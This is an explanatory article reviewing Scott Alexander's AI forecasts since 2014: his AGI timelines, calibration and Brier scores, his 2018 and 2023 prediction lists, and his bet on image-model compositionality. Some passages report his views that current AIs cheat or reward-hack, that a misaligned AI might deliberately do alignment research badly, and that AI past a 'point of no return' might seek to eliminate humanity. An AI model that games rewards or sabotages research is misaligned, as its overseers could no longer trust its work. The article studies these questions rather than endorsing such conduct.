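# Scott Alexander's AI forecasts: how they changed, how accurate they were, and whether they lean toward fast progress

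## What Scott Alexander has expected from AI since 2014

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and essayist. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex until 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. AI has been one of his regular subjects since 2014. He publishes lists of predictions with probabilities attached, he made a public bet about image models, and he co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. These forecasts can be used to test the natural suspicion that someone who worries about AI as much as he does expects it sooner than it comes.

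Alexander's views on what AI can do, when it will do more, and how dangerous it will be have changed separately. For most of the period since 2014, he had firm opinions about capabilities and risk but no date of his own.

### Timelines, calibration and lean

A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a given level, such as 25% by one year and 50% by a later one. The most important level here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define so differently that the date can shift by decades. A forecast resolves when events show whether it came true under the forecaster's stated criteria.

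Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy across a set of N forecasts, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A lean is a consistent error in one direction, and a forecaster with a fast lean expects AI advances sooner, or more often, than they occur.

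A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still lean toward fast AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to ten political events and 70% to ten AI advances, and nine of the political events happen but only five of the advances. Fourteen of the twenty predictions came true, which matches the 70% forecast, and the overall Brier score is a respectable 0.21. On AI alone the score is 0.29, worse than answering 50% every time. This could still be bad luck, since a forecaster with no lean would see five or fewer of the ten advances happen about 15% of the time.

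### 2015 to 2019: arguments with borrowed dates

Alexander traces his interest in AI risk to about 2007. In May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he answered journalists who had written that real AI researchers did not share the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by listing prominent researchers who took the subject seriously. Some of them had made bold forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected it in the mid-2020s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected it by 2040.

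Alexander adopted neither date. He agreed "whole-heartedly" with the sceptics that AI was nowhere near human level and that no obvious path led there. He cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He warned that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to reply, and concluded only that the problem could well arrive within a generation or two. He added that Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worry, expected AI significantly later than the survey's respondents did. Alexander thought the two camps hardly disagreed about when AI would come, but did disagree about when to start preparing.

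A week later he set out his own argument in another Slate Star Codex essay, *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*. It runs in five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue to AI far above human level.
3. Such an AI will eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that human survival depends on its goals.
4. Useful research on those goals is possible now.
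5. Since it is possible, people should start.

He put more than 95% on each of the first three and around 50% on each of the last two. If each of the first three figures assumes that the previous step holds, together they imply at least an 86% chance that, unless humanity destroys itself first, its survival will eventually depend on an AI's goals. That is a strong opinion about risk, but nobody can score it as a forecast because "eventually" sets no deadline. The only year in the argument is the survey's 2040. He used it as a deadline, which left 25 years to solve a class of problems that includes Pascal's Wager, a problem philosophers had already worked on for 345 years.

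The same essay contains two views about capabilities that are easier to check against later events. One is an argument from evolution. Alexander wrote that humans had evolved from chimpanzees in a couple of million years (a year later he put it at about five million), which he thought was long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to redesign one. If so, the hard part of intelligence was reaching the level of a rat, and the first rat-level AI would already contain most of the discoveries needed for a human-level one, with the rest coming from processing power. He offered this as a hypothesis ("If this is right"), several years before large language models made such ideas common.

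His other view was about AI systems that tamper with their own measure of success. He expected a program that learns from rewards to behave well at the level of a dog, probably still well at the level of a human, and to start hacking its reward mechanism only once it was superintelligent. By June 2026 he was writing that many current AIs "already cheat or reward-hack". This is not quite the same behavior, since gaming a test takes less ability than rewiring one's own reward. He had also mentioned an evolutionary program that corrupted its scoring function in 2015. Still, trouble of this general kind came at a lower level of ability than he had expected, so if this counts as an error, he underestimated the problem and expected it too late.

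Most of the dates in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which Alexander wrote for newcomers in 2016, are illustrations rather than forecasts, so it would be unfair to score them. He made them up to show how takeoff, the passage from below-human to above-human AI, might feel at different speeds. In the slow version, computers match a rat in 2020, an average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. In the moderate version, AI is still below a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066. He got the moderate version's dates by adding fifty years to the history of computer Go, in which programs had gone from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion in six months. The only actual forecast in the part on timing is again the survey's 2040.

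In 2016, Alexander asserted that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. That claim was out of date by 2023. According to an editor's note later added to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, beat 89% of human test-takers on the SAT, the standard American college admission test.

The first language model to make an impression on Alexander was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It answered a homework question about the American Civil War with an essay that had the right vocabulary but a wandering argument. When given a battle with Tolkien's orcs, it wrote a scene in which characters came and went for no reason. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander compared these texts to dreams. He argued that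 the brain is also largely a prediction machine, and that during sleep it makes predictions with no incoming data to correct them. He guessed that any weak prediction machine might produce dream logic, and that the best AI of 2019 was therefore about as good as a brain running at 5% of capacity.

When a machine-learning researcher wrote to him that GPT-2 was only "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher", Alexander replied that people are pattern matchers too (read on the SSC Podcast, 2019). He thought GPT-2 had reduced a million battle scenes to the concept of a battle scene and built a new one from it, and that humans do the same with more power. He also argued that if such a predictor had near-infinite data and computing power and were prompted with "P != NP", a famous problem in computer science, it should be able to continue with a proof, because the simplest way to predict proofs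 well is to contain a model of mathematics.

This applies the rat-brain argument of 2015 to a real system, and the direction has held up well. But a reader of these essays in 2019 could tell only that Alexander thought more scale might be enough, not whether he expected the result in 2025 or 2060.

### 2023: ten to forty years

Before Alexander committed to a range, he had examined why such ranges are unreliable. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, he compared three ways of forecasting AI: asking AI researchers, asking skilled forecasters, and building a model.

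The researchers took part in two surveys by Katja Grace. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when AI would pass 32 milestones. By early 2023 their median answers looked very accurate, with six milestones predicted too early, six too late, and only one miss outside their 90% confidence range. They correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023. "I certainly didn't expect that, back in 2016!" Alexander wrote. This is slight evidence about his own lean, since by his own account he would have predicted a later date for this milestone than the experts did.

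Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly new respondents, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Respondents predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, though a program had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. Alexander's explanation was that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few for easy things and fifty for hard ones. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 gave some of the same numbers, which happened to be right in 2016.

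Alexander was just as interested in how wording affected the answers. Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked nearly the same question about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2138, 77 years later. Alexander had written about this inconsistency before, on Slate Star Codex. The respondents rated AI research as the hardest occupation to automate, at 80 years, but expected full automation to take 125. He wondered which unnamed job would take the extra four decades.

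Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, did not reassure him either. They first expected a fairly weak version of general AI in 2055. Their predicted date fell to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3, rose gradually, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper that mostly confirmed existing trends.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, built the model. Alexander reviewed her report on biological anchors on his blog in 2022 and summarised it again for *Asterisk*. Cotra starts from the computing power of the human brain and estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI of the same size. In 2020 that much computing cost more than the entire US economy produced in a year. But computers get cheaper, economies grow, and investors become willing to spend more on AI, so the budget eventually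 covers the price. Cotra's forecast is the date when that happens. It depends on several uncertain inputs, including the brain's computing power and how efficiently machines use their computing power. Cotra averaged over these inputs and got a median of 2052.

Alexander found Cotra's answers convincing on the obvious objection, that having a computer of the right size does not mean knowing how to build a mind. But it bothered him that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040, twelve years earlier than her forecast of two years before. By his count, one and a half of her four reasons were that GPT models were more impressive than expected, one was a lower bar for what counted as transformative AI, and one and a half were corrections to inputs such as the price of computing. He had hoped that an explicit model would keep a forecaster from being swayed by the news.

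He still estimated that AI "able to do anything humans can do" would come 10 to 40 years from 2023, with room for error on both sides. He presented this as the best guess that existing methods could produce, so it is only partly a personal timeline. He also told readers not to adjust it for the forecasters' supposed hype or conservatism, because the forecasters had already tried to allow for both.

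### June 2026: 25%, 50%, 75%

Alexander gave his fullest timeline in June 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

His reasoning starts from the claim that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but cannot stay on course. It gets confused, hallucinates, and has little grasp of its own situation. To estimate the rate of improvement, he relied on time-horizon measurements by the evaluation group METR, which track how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. That length has grown exponentially, and extending the curve gives a date near the early end of his range. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward, though he called this one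 of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or an inability to learn on the job, could push it back. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and preferred the later dates of its member Eli Lifland to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones, in part for what he called "cowardly Outside View reasons".

He then estimated a median of four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He based this on chess and Go, where, as he had described in 2016, AI took a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. His median was ten years for AGI to spread through the economy until it does half of knowledge work, and also ten years for AI that could produce a century of technology in a year.

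| When and where | What was to arrive | Date | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015, Slate Star Codex | Human-level AI | 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 (researchers' survey) | – |
| 2016, *Superintelligence FAQ* | Human-level AI | "As early as 2040" (same survey) | No change |
| 2023, Alexander | AI able to do anything humans can do | 2033 to 2063 | New sources; definition similar |
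| 2025, remark quoted in Astral Codex Ten | Not defined in the remark | Median in the later 2020s or early 2030s | Definition unclear, so not comparable |
| June 2026, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Much lower bar than in 2023 |

Alexander's expected dates for advanced AI probably moved earlier between 2023 and 2026, but the published numbers are not comparable enough to tell how much. His 2023 range began in 2033, while his 2026 timeline puts close to half its probability before then. Much of that difference arises because the 2026 timeline covers only knowledge work, which excludes folding laundry, assembling things and other physical tasks. He also forecast AI that can run labs and factories well enough to compress a century of technology into a year. Adding his median gap to his median date puts that at roughly 2044,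 though adding medians is only a rough guide. That date is well inside the 2023 range, even though the bar is higher than the one he used in 2023.

Compared with 2025, Alexander's forecast may instead have moved later. In a footnote, he denied having changed his mind since AI 2027, and quoted an earlier remark that other members of the team, "including me", had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. A median of 2034 is just past the end of that range. But the remark covered several people and gave no definition, so his denial may be fair.

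Alexander's percentages are also hard to reconcile with his modal scenario, the single most likely course of events, which he described as AGI in 2031. He put 25% on the rest of 2026 plus all of 2027, so at least one of those two years must have a probability of 12.5% or more. For 2031 to be more likely than that year, it would need more than half of the total probability he gave to the seven years from 2028 to 2034, and a smooth curve would not put so much on one year. The 2031 date is probably best read as a plausible story, with the three percentages as the forecast.

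No AGI date in the table had come due by December 2026. The first will be his 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which will add 0.06 to a Brier tally if AGI has not arrived by then and 0.56 if it has. One such result will be weak evidence about whether his forecasts lean toward fast progress. In another footnote, Alexander makes the whole timeline conditional on there being no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. He gave a 40% chance that the US and China would agree to a well-designed pause before AI passed the point of no return, when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His unconditional dates must therefore be later than the ones people will quote.

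### Risk

In June 2026, Alexander put the chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, given how much effort companies were putting into safety. He put it at 50% if companies made only the effort that ordinary commercial incentives would produce. If humanity survives that point, he saw a 30% chance that AI permanently curtails humanity's potential in some other way, for instance by serving a regime with abhorrent values. Together, the 20% and 30% estimates imply a 44% chance of one of these bad outcomes.

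Alexander was hopeful partly because AI able to solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human ones) might arrive before AI able to take over, and could then solve the problem for us. He also found language models surprisingly friendly. But he worried that alignment is a philosophical problem, unlike the tasks with clear right answers that companies train AI to do, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately do the research badly. He admitted to being more optimistic than most people who study the question, and suspected this was because he did not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

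Alexander's 20% estimate may deserve little weight, and he was open about this. He had held the same estimate before he thought a pause was realistic. If a pause would remove the danger, a 40% chance of one should have cut the estimate to 12%. He kept it at 20%, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already going well and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger. He also conceded that he might be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

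No one will be able to score that estimate in the ordinary way, because no one will be left to do so if the worst happens. Some related forecasts could resolve sooner. Besides the 40% chance of a pause, Alexander gives a 50% chance on Astral Codex Ten that there will be a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as terrorism did after September 11 or COVID did in March 2020.

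## Predictions with probabilities: the lists of 2018 and 2023

None of Alexander's AGI dates has arrived yet, but hundreds of his smaller predictions can already be checked. From 2014, he began each year by listing possible events with a probability for each, and after the year ended he published how many had happened. In 2018 and 2023 he also made lists of predictions for the next five years, which contain most of his scorable forecasts about AI.

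### The yearly lists

Alexander grouped his predictions by probability and checked how many in each group came true. A reader of the economics blog Econlib (2017) copied out the results for 2016. Alexander gave the results for two later years in the Astral Codex Ten posts *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

| Probability given | Came true, 2016 | Came true, 2020 | Came true, 2021 | Three years together |
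|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |
| 95% or 99% | 12 of 12 | – | 8 of 8 | – |

Overall, the predictions were well calibrated. Those given a 60% chance came true little more than half the time, but the other groups were within a few points of their stated probabilities.

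His worst year was 2020, when he estimated that he was about 10% overconfident, after being 4% underconfident in 2019. He attributed most of the mistakes to expecting COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and to not foreseeing a conflict with the *New York Times* that led him to take down his blog. One wrong belief can make a dozen predictions wrong at once. This can happen with AI forecasts too, since a forecaster's AI predictions tend to rest on the same few beliefs.

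Hardly any of these predictions were about AI. *SSC predicts 2017* reproduces the public items from that year's list of 105, and none is about AI. None of the public items for 2020 and 2021 is about what AI would be able to do. The closest are three from 2021 about where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, might move its offices. The 2019 list had one prediction about AI, a 90% chance that no city would let an ordinary person ride in a self-driving car without an attendant. The yearly results therefore show that Alexander is careful with probabilities, but they give almost no evidence about his judgement of AI.

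His scoring method could also hide a lean toward fast or slow progress. To simplify the grouping, he turned each prediction below 50% into its opposite, so that a 30% chance of an event became a 70% chance of no event. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten AI advances, of which five happen, and 30% to each of ten harder ones, of which one happens. After the conversion, the 70% group contains five correct predictions that an advance would happen and nine that one would not. Since 14 of the 20 predictions are correct, or exactly 70%, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But the original probabilities add up to ten expected advances, and only six happened. Finding a lean therefore requires comparing the number of advances expected under the original probabilities with the number that occurred.

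### The 2018 list

By February 2018 Alexander thought the yearly lists were becoming less useful, because little changes in a year. In Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018) he published predictions to be graded on 15 February 2023. Five of them are about what AI would be able to do or how widely people would use it. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, responded with his own probabilities for most of the list.

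| Prediction for February 2023 | Alexander | McCluskey | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can order a ride in a self-driving car somewhere in the US | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
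| AI beats a top human player at the strategy game StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Expected number of events | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2 |

The first item came true in October 2020, when the robotaxi company Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the general public. A stricter standard would put the date later. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), a bettor recounted losing about a dozen even-odds bets that self-driving ride services would reach ten US cities by July 2023, and named Phoenix in 2022 as the first service that might have met the terms. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) described riding in driverless taxis in San Francisco in May 2022, though the service covered only part of the city and ran for limited hours.

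The target of five of the ten largest cities was far from being met. Even in 2025, Waymo alone fell short of it. Waymo served five major US cities that year, according to Brooks, but one of them, San Francisco, is not among the ten largest.

Neither of the predictions about trucks and cars on sale can have come true, judging by McCluskey's review of his own record in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023). McCluskey had given both a higher probability than Alexander had, and after Alexander graded the list himself, McCluskey conceded that he had done "much worse than Scott" on them.

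StarCraft is the most disputable of the outcomes graded yes. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz by five games to none. Komincz was strong but not the world champion, and that version of AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. Komincz later won a live game against a version that had to use the camera. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, which graded a different set of forecasts, the grader said that the comments and sources supplied had changed their opinion on StarCraft.

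With two events counted as having happened, the squared errors are:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)²

= 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.32

Dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.064. The same calculation for McCluskey gives 0.202, and nearly all of the difference comes from the forecasts about trucks and cars on sale.

If the StarCraft item is counted as a no, Alexander's score rises to 0.144, with one event happening when he expected 2.2. His score also rises to 0.144 if Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is counted as a self-driving car, although it was a driver-assistance package that needed a watchful driver. That would make three events, more than he expected. If a taxi with limited hours and a limited area doesn't satisfy the first item, his score is 0.184. He does worse than a forecaster who always says 50% only if both yeses are counted as noes, which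 raises his score to 0.264.

Alexander was also somewhat lucky. If his probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been 0.176, because events given 70% should fail 30% of the time. All five items went the way he thought more likely. That would have had about a 25% chance of happening if the items were independent, but four of the five depend on self-driving vehicles. The list is good evidence that he did not share the optimism about self-driving cars that was common in 2018 and that McCluskey held. It is weak evidence about his views on the rest of AI, and it has no numbered item about language models, the technology that mattered most by 2023. He had allowed for this, giving an 80% chance that he would "totally miss" the most important trend of the five years.

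### The forecasts without probabilities

Alexander introduced the numbered items with a paragraph of AI forecasts that covers more topics besides cars. He correctly predicted that there would be no "Truckpocalypse" (a sudden mass replacement of truck drivers) and no obvious sign of large-scale technological unemployment. In January 2023 the US unemployment rate was 3.4%, the lowest in more than fifty years. McCluskey had given an 80% chance that he himself would come to believe technological unemployment was accelerating. He later wrote that he had been very wrong about the causes of unemployment in the 2020 recession.

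Alexander was about half right about how people would react to AI. He predicted that AI would achieve spectacular things and that nobody would admit they meant anything broader. He wrote that if AI could produce images and stories from a prompt, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art or storytelling. By the end of 2022 AI could do both, and plenty of people reacted that way. But he also wrote that nothing before 2023 would "encourage anyone to change this way of thinking". That was too strong, since the Metaculus forecasters and Cotra had moved their dates for advanced AI much closer by then.

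McCluskey's version of this forecast has proved more accurate. He expected people who denied that AI was approaching human intelligence to point to its dumb mistakes, and expected few of them to argue about whether a task such as translation really tests understanding. In his next list, Alexander makes a forecast about this kind of argument, giving a 30% chance that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for finding such mistakes, will still be able to find at least three ordinary situations in which the best language models usually make errors that no teenager would.

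Alexander also expected AI safety to take up about the same share of "the public imagination" in 2023 as in 2018. This was probably still roughly true when the forecast came due. Five weeks later, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems became world news, and the forecast would have been wrong had it come due a few months later. In a numbered item, he had given 50% to AI risk becoming more widely accepted as a field, 40% to no change and 10% to a decline, so he was less sure of stability than his prose suggests. To the extent that he was wrong, he expected too little change.

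### The 2023 list for 2028

In February 2023, Alexander graded the old list and made a new one for 2028, with far more about AI. McCluskey again gave his own probabilities alongside Alexander's. The table covers twelve items about what AI can do or how people use it, and shows where each stood in December 2026.

| By 2028 | Alexander | McCluskey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directly causes a visible bump or dip in a big economic indicator, such as GDP | 15% | 12% or 20% | Unclear |
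| Off-the-shelf AI reaches a mediocre human's level at a random computer game, with unlimited practice against itself | 25% | 35% | Unclear |
| AI learns a new computer game about as fast as a human does | 10% | 30% | Unclear |
| A useful product gives AI a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | Too vague to bet on | Happened |
| AI makes a short cartoon roughly as ordered | 40% | 75% | Happened |
| AI makes a film to order that equals big-budget films | 2% | 6% | Not yet |
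| AI writes a philosophy paper good enough for a journal | 65% | 70% | Unclear, probably yes |
| AI writes poetry that Alexander cannot tell from his favourite poets' | 70% | 80% | Unclear, probably yes |
| AI's skill at designing drugs brings a notable rise in new drug applications | 20% | 15% | Not yet |
| Something else in science at least as exciting | 30% | 30% | Happened |
| 350,000 Americans talk monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach | 5% | 6% | Unclear |
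| 350,000 Americans talk weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion | 33% | 40% | Happened |

Four items appear to have come true. Companies have sold reasoning models since 2024, and the intermediate steps these models write before they answer are a scratchpad in the sense Alexander meant. Chatbots that remember past conversations are also common. Video models can turn a written request into a short cartoon. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is surely as exciting as a rise in drug applications. The companion item requires only about 0.1% of Americans to have an AI companion. Alexander said he would accept a cultural phenomenon of the right size as proof, and AI companions had become one by 2025.

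The unclear items are mostly unclear because their criteria are loose. Spending on data centres has visibly raised US investment and growth, but Alexander may not count the cost of building AI as an effect of AI. McCluskey foresaw that the computer game items might be too unclear to resolve. He put the chance of this at 40% for the easier item and 45% for the harder one, so the 35% and 30% in the table are his chances of a clear yes. The therapist item depends on how companies advertise their AI. McCluskey expected millions of people to use AI as a therapist, but thought companies would be too cautious to call it one.

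Alexander does not require a journal to accept the philosophy paper, as long as everyone agrees that one would. The best models of 2026 can probably write such a paper, although philosophers are unlikely to agree unanimously that a journal would accept it. The poetry item depends on how well Alexander himself can recognize the poetry of Byron, Pope and Tennyson.

Scoring the list now would be misleading, because an item like "AI can do this by 2028" can come true in any month but can fail only at the deadline. Every item that resolves early is therefore a yes, and a forecaster who gave it less than 100% looks too pessimistic. On the four settled items alone, Alexander's Brier score is 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. If the other eight all fail, his final score will be 0.22. If only the philosophy and poetry items come true among those eight, it will be 0.16,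 about what a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would expect on this list.

The same problem makes McCluskey's forecasts look better than they should. He gave a higher probability than Alexander on eight of the eleven items he forecast and a clearly lower one only on drug applications, so he is bound to look better while the only predictions resolved are those that came true. On the 2018 list, his higher probabilities looked no worse than Alexander's until the deadline passed without the predicted trucks.

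Counting successes partly avoids this problem, because the total can only rise. Alexander's twelve probabilities add up to 3.65 expected events, and four have already happened. He therefore expected slightly too few, which is a lean toward slow progress. If the total stays at four, the lean is tiny. Four or more events would happen 53% of the time if his probabilities were right and the items were independent. The lean also depends on the scratchpad item, which McCluskey thought too vague to bet on. Without that item, three events have happened against 3.15 expected, so there is no slow lean yet.

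If the philosophy and poetry predictions both come true, the count will be at least six. A count that high would occur only about 10% of the time if Alexander's probabilities were right, so it would be real evidence that they were too low. Two predictions outside the table also suggest this. He gave a 70% chance that AI would be able to make pornographic deepfakes to order and a 30% chance that ordinary people would have access to such a tool, and both have happened.

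Alexander most clearly underestimated AI on the cartoon, giving 40% to something that video models could do years before the deadline. McCluskey gave it 75%. Alexander's 2% forecast for film may turn out to be a larger underestimate. Users of the forecasting site Manifold have traded on a similar question, whether AI will be able to produce a complete, good film to order by early 2028, such as a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The result has to be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film, which is a slightly easier test than Alexander's. Traders put the chance at 38% at one point, and although the price later fell, it stayed far above 2%. If AI passes Alexander's test in time, that forecast will add 0.96 to his total squared error, three times as much as all five capability items on the 2018 list together.

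## The bet that image models would learn to follow complex prompts

Alexander's longest-running public test of an AI forecast is a $100 bet about image models. In June 2022 he was trying to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, an image model OpenAI had announced two months earlier. It drew well but was bad at image compositionality, which means giving each object in a prompt the right attributes and place. When Alexander asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman, half raven.

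Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of DALL-E 2's problems with complex prompts, and expected them to "go away with a few months of future research". Vitor, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, thought this naive, arguing that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world and that a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as AGI.

### The terms

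Alexander first offered to bet $100 that an AI would draw the raven picture before 2025. Vitor wanted a broader test, and they settled on five scenes:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
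4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image model they could access and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

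Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022) explains why Alexander took the bet. Gary Marcus had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and Alexander put them to a newer version of GPT-3. Of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. On the six the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it four and a half points. He expected image models to improve in the same way. He thought that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of the problems with complex prompts.

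### Five rounds

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 claimed (cat, llama, farmer); 1 of 5 granted (cat) | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 (cat, farmer) | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (cat, farmer, llama) | Alexander alone |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

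Alexander declared victory after three months, in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had not released Imagen to the public, but an employee ran the prompts for him. Imagen refused to draw people, so he replaced the humans with robots. Readers objected that this made the cat prompt easier, because robots wear top hats in far fewer pictures than men do. They also saw no farmer in the images, and no bell on the llama's tail.

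Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, then had ten of his professional raters judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. When Chen showed raters some of the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a cathedral around the robot. Alexander withdrew his claim in October 2022 and added it to *Mistakes*, the public list of his errors on Astral Codex Ten.

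Many forecasters expected Alexander to win the bet by the end of 2023. Prediction market users thought there was a 62% chance that Chen would grant him the win that year, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%. In January 2024, Surge AI ran the prompts on DALL-E 3 and on Midjourney, another popular image model. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures passed, but none of its other thirty images did. Midjourney failed on all fifty. Some forecasters were furious with Chen, and they may have been wrong partly because they underestimated how strict he would be.

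Alexander could not reach Chen to grade the Imagen 3 pictures of December 2024, so he let the bet continue. A reader who tried the same model counted four successes, while Alexander had counted three. On 1 June 2025 another reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, and Alexander published the pictures that July in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. All five were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted a basketball of slightly doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

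Alexander's post incorrectly gives GPT-4o's release date as May 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o as a language model in May 2024 and added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. A model that could win the bet therefore probably existed two months before the deadline.

### Too fast on the details, right on the deadline

In June 2022 Alexander named four different dates for roughly the same advance, and only the last of them held up.

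Alexander's forecast of a "few months" was much too fast. By Surge AI's strict marking, the best model passed one prompt after three months and two after nineteen. Even by his own count, the next model to pass three came after about thirty months. "A year or two" was also too fast, since DALL-E 3 arrived on schedule in autumn 2023 and failed. He would probably also have lost the bet he first offered, because both DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 failed the raven prompt in 2024. The June 2025 deadline was late enough, and GPT-4o easily beat the required score.

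The win is good evidence against Vitor's view, but only modest evidence that Alexander can predict when advances will happen. He gave no probability, and accepting an even-odds bet shows only that he thought he would probably win, which could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance.

His early claim of victory is more worrying. He judged an ambiguous result in his own favour and then took it as support for the "general finding that AI progress is faster than expected". Anyone who does this regularly will come to believe AI is moving faster than it is, even if each forecast was reasonable when made. In this case he accepted the raters' verdict within weeks and waited almost three more years.

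### The 100 trillion parameters

Vitor also accused Alexander of making a similar mistake before. In June 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, Alexander had suggested that models like it would have 100 trillion parameters in about two years. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Alexander did not dispute the figure, but said he had called it "irresponsible" at the time and had not meant it as a precise prediction. He added that language models with 10 trillion parameters already existed. Vitor asked around and reported that those models were not comparable. GPT-3 is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on every word, while the larger models used only a small share of theirs at a time.

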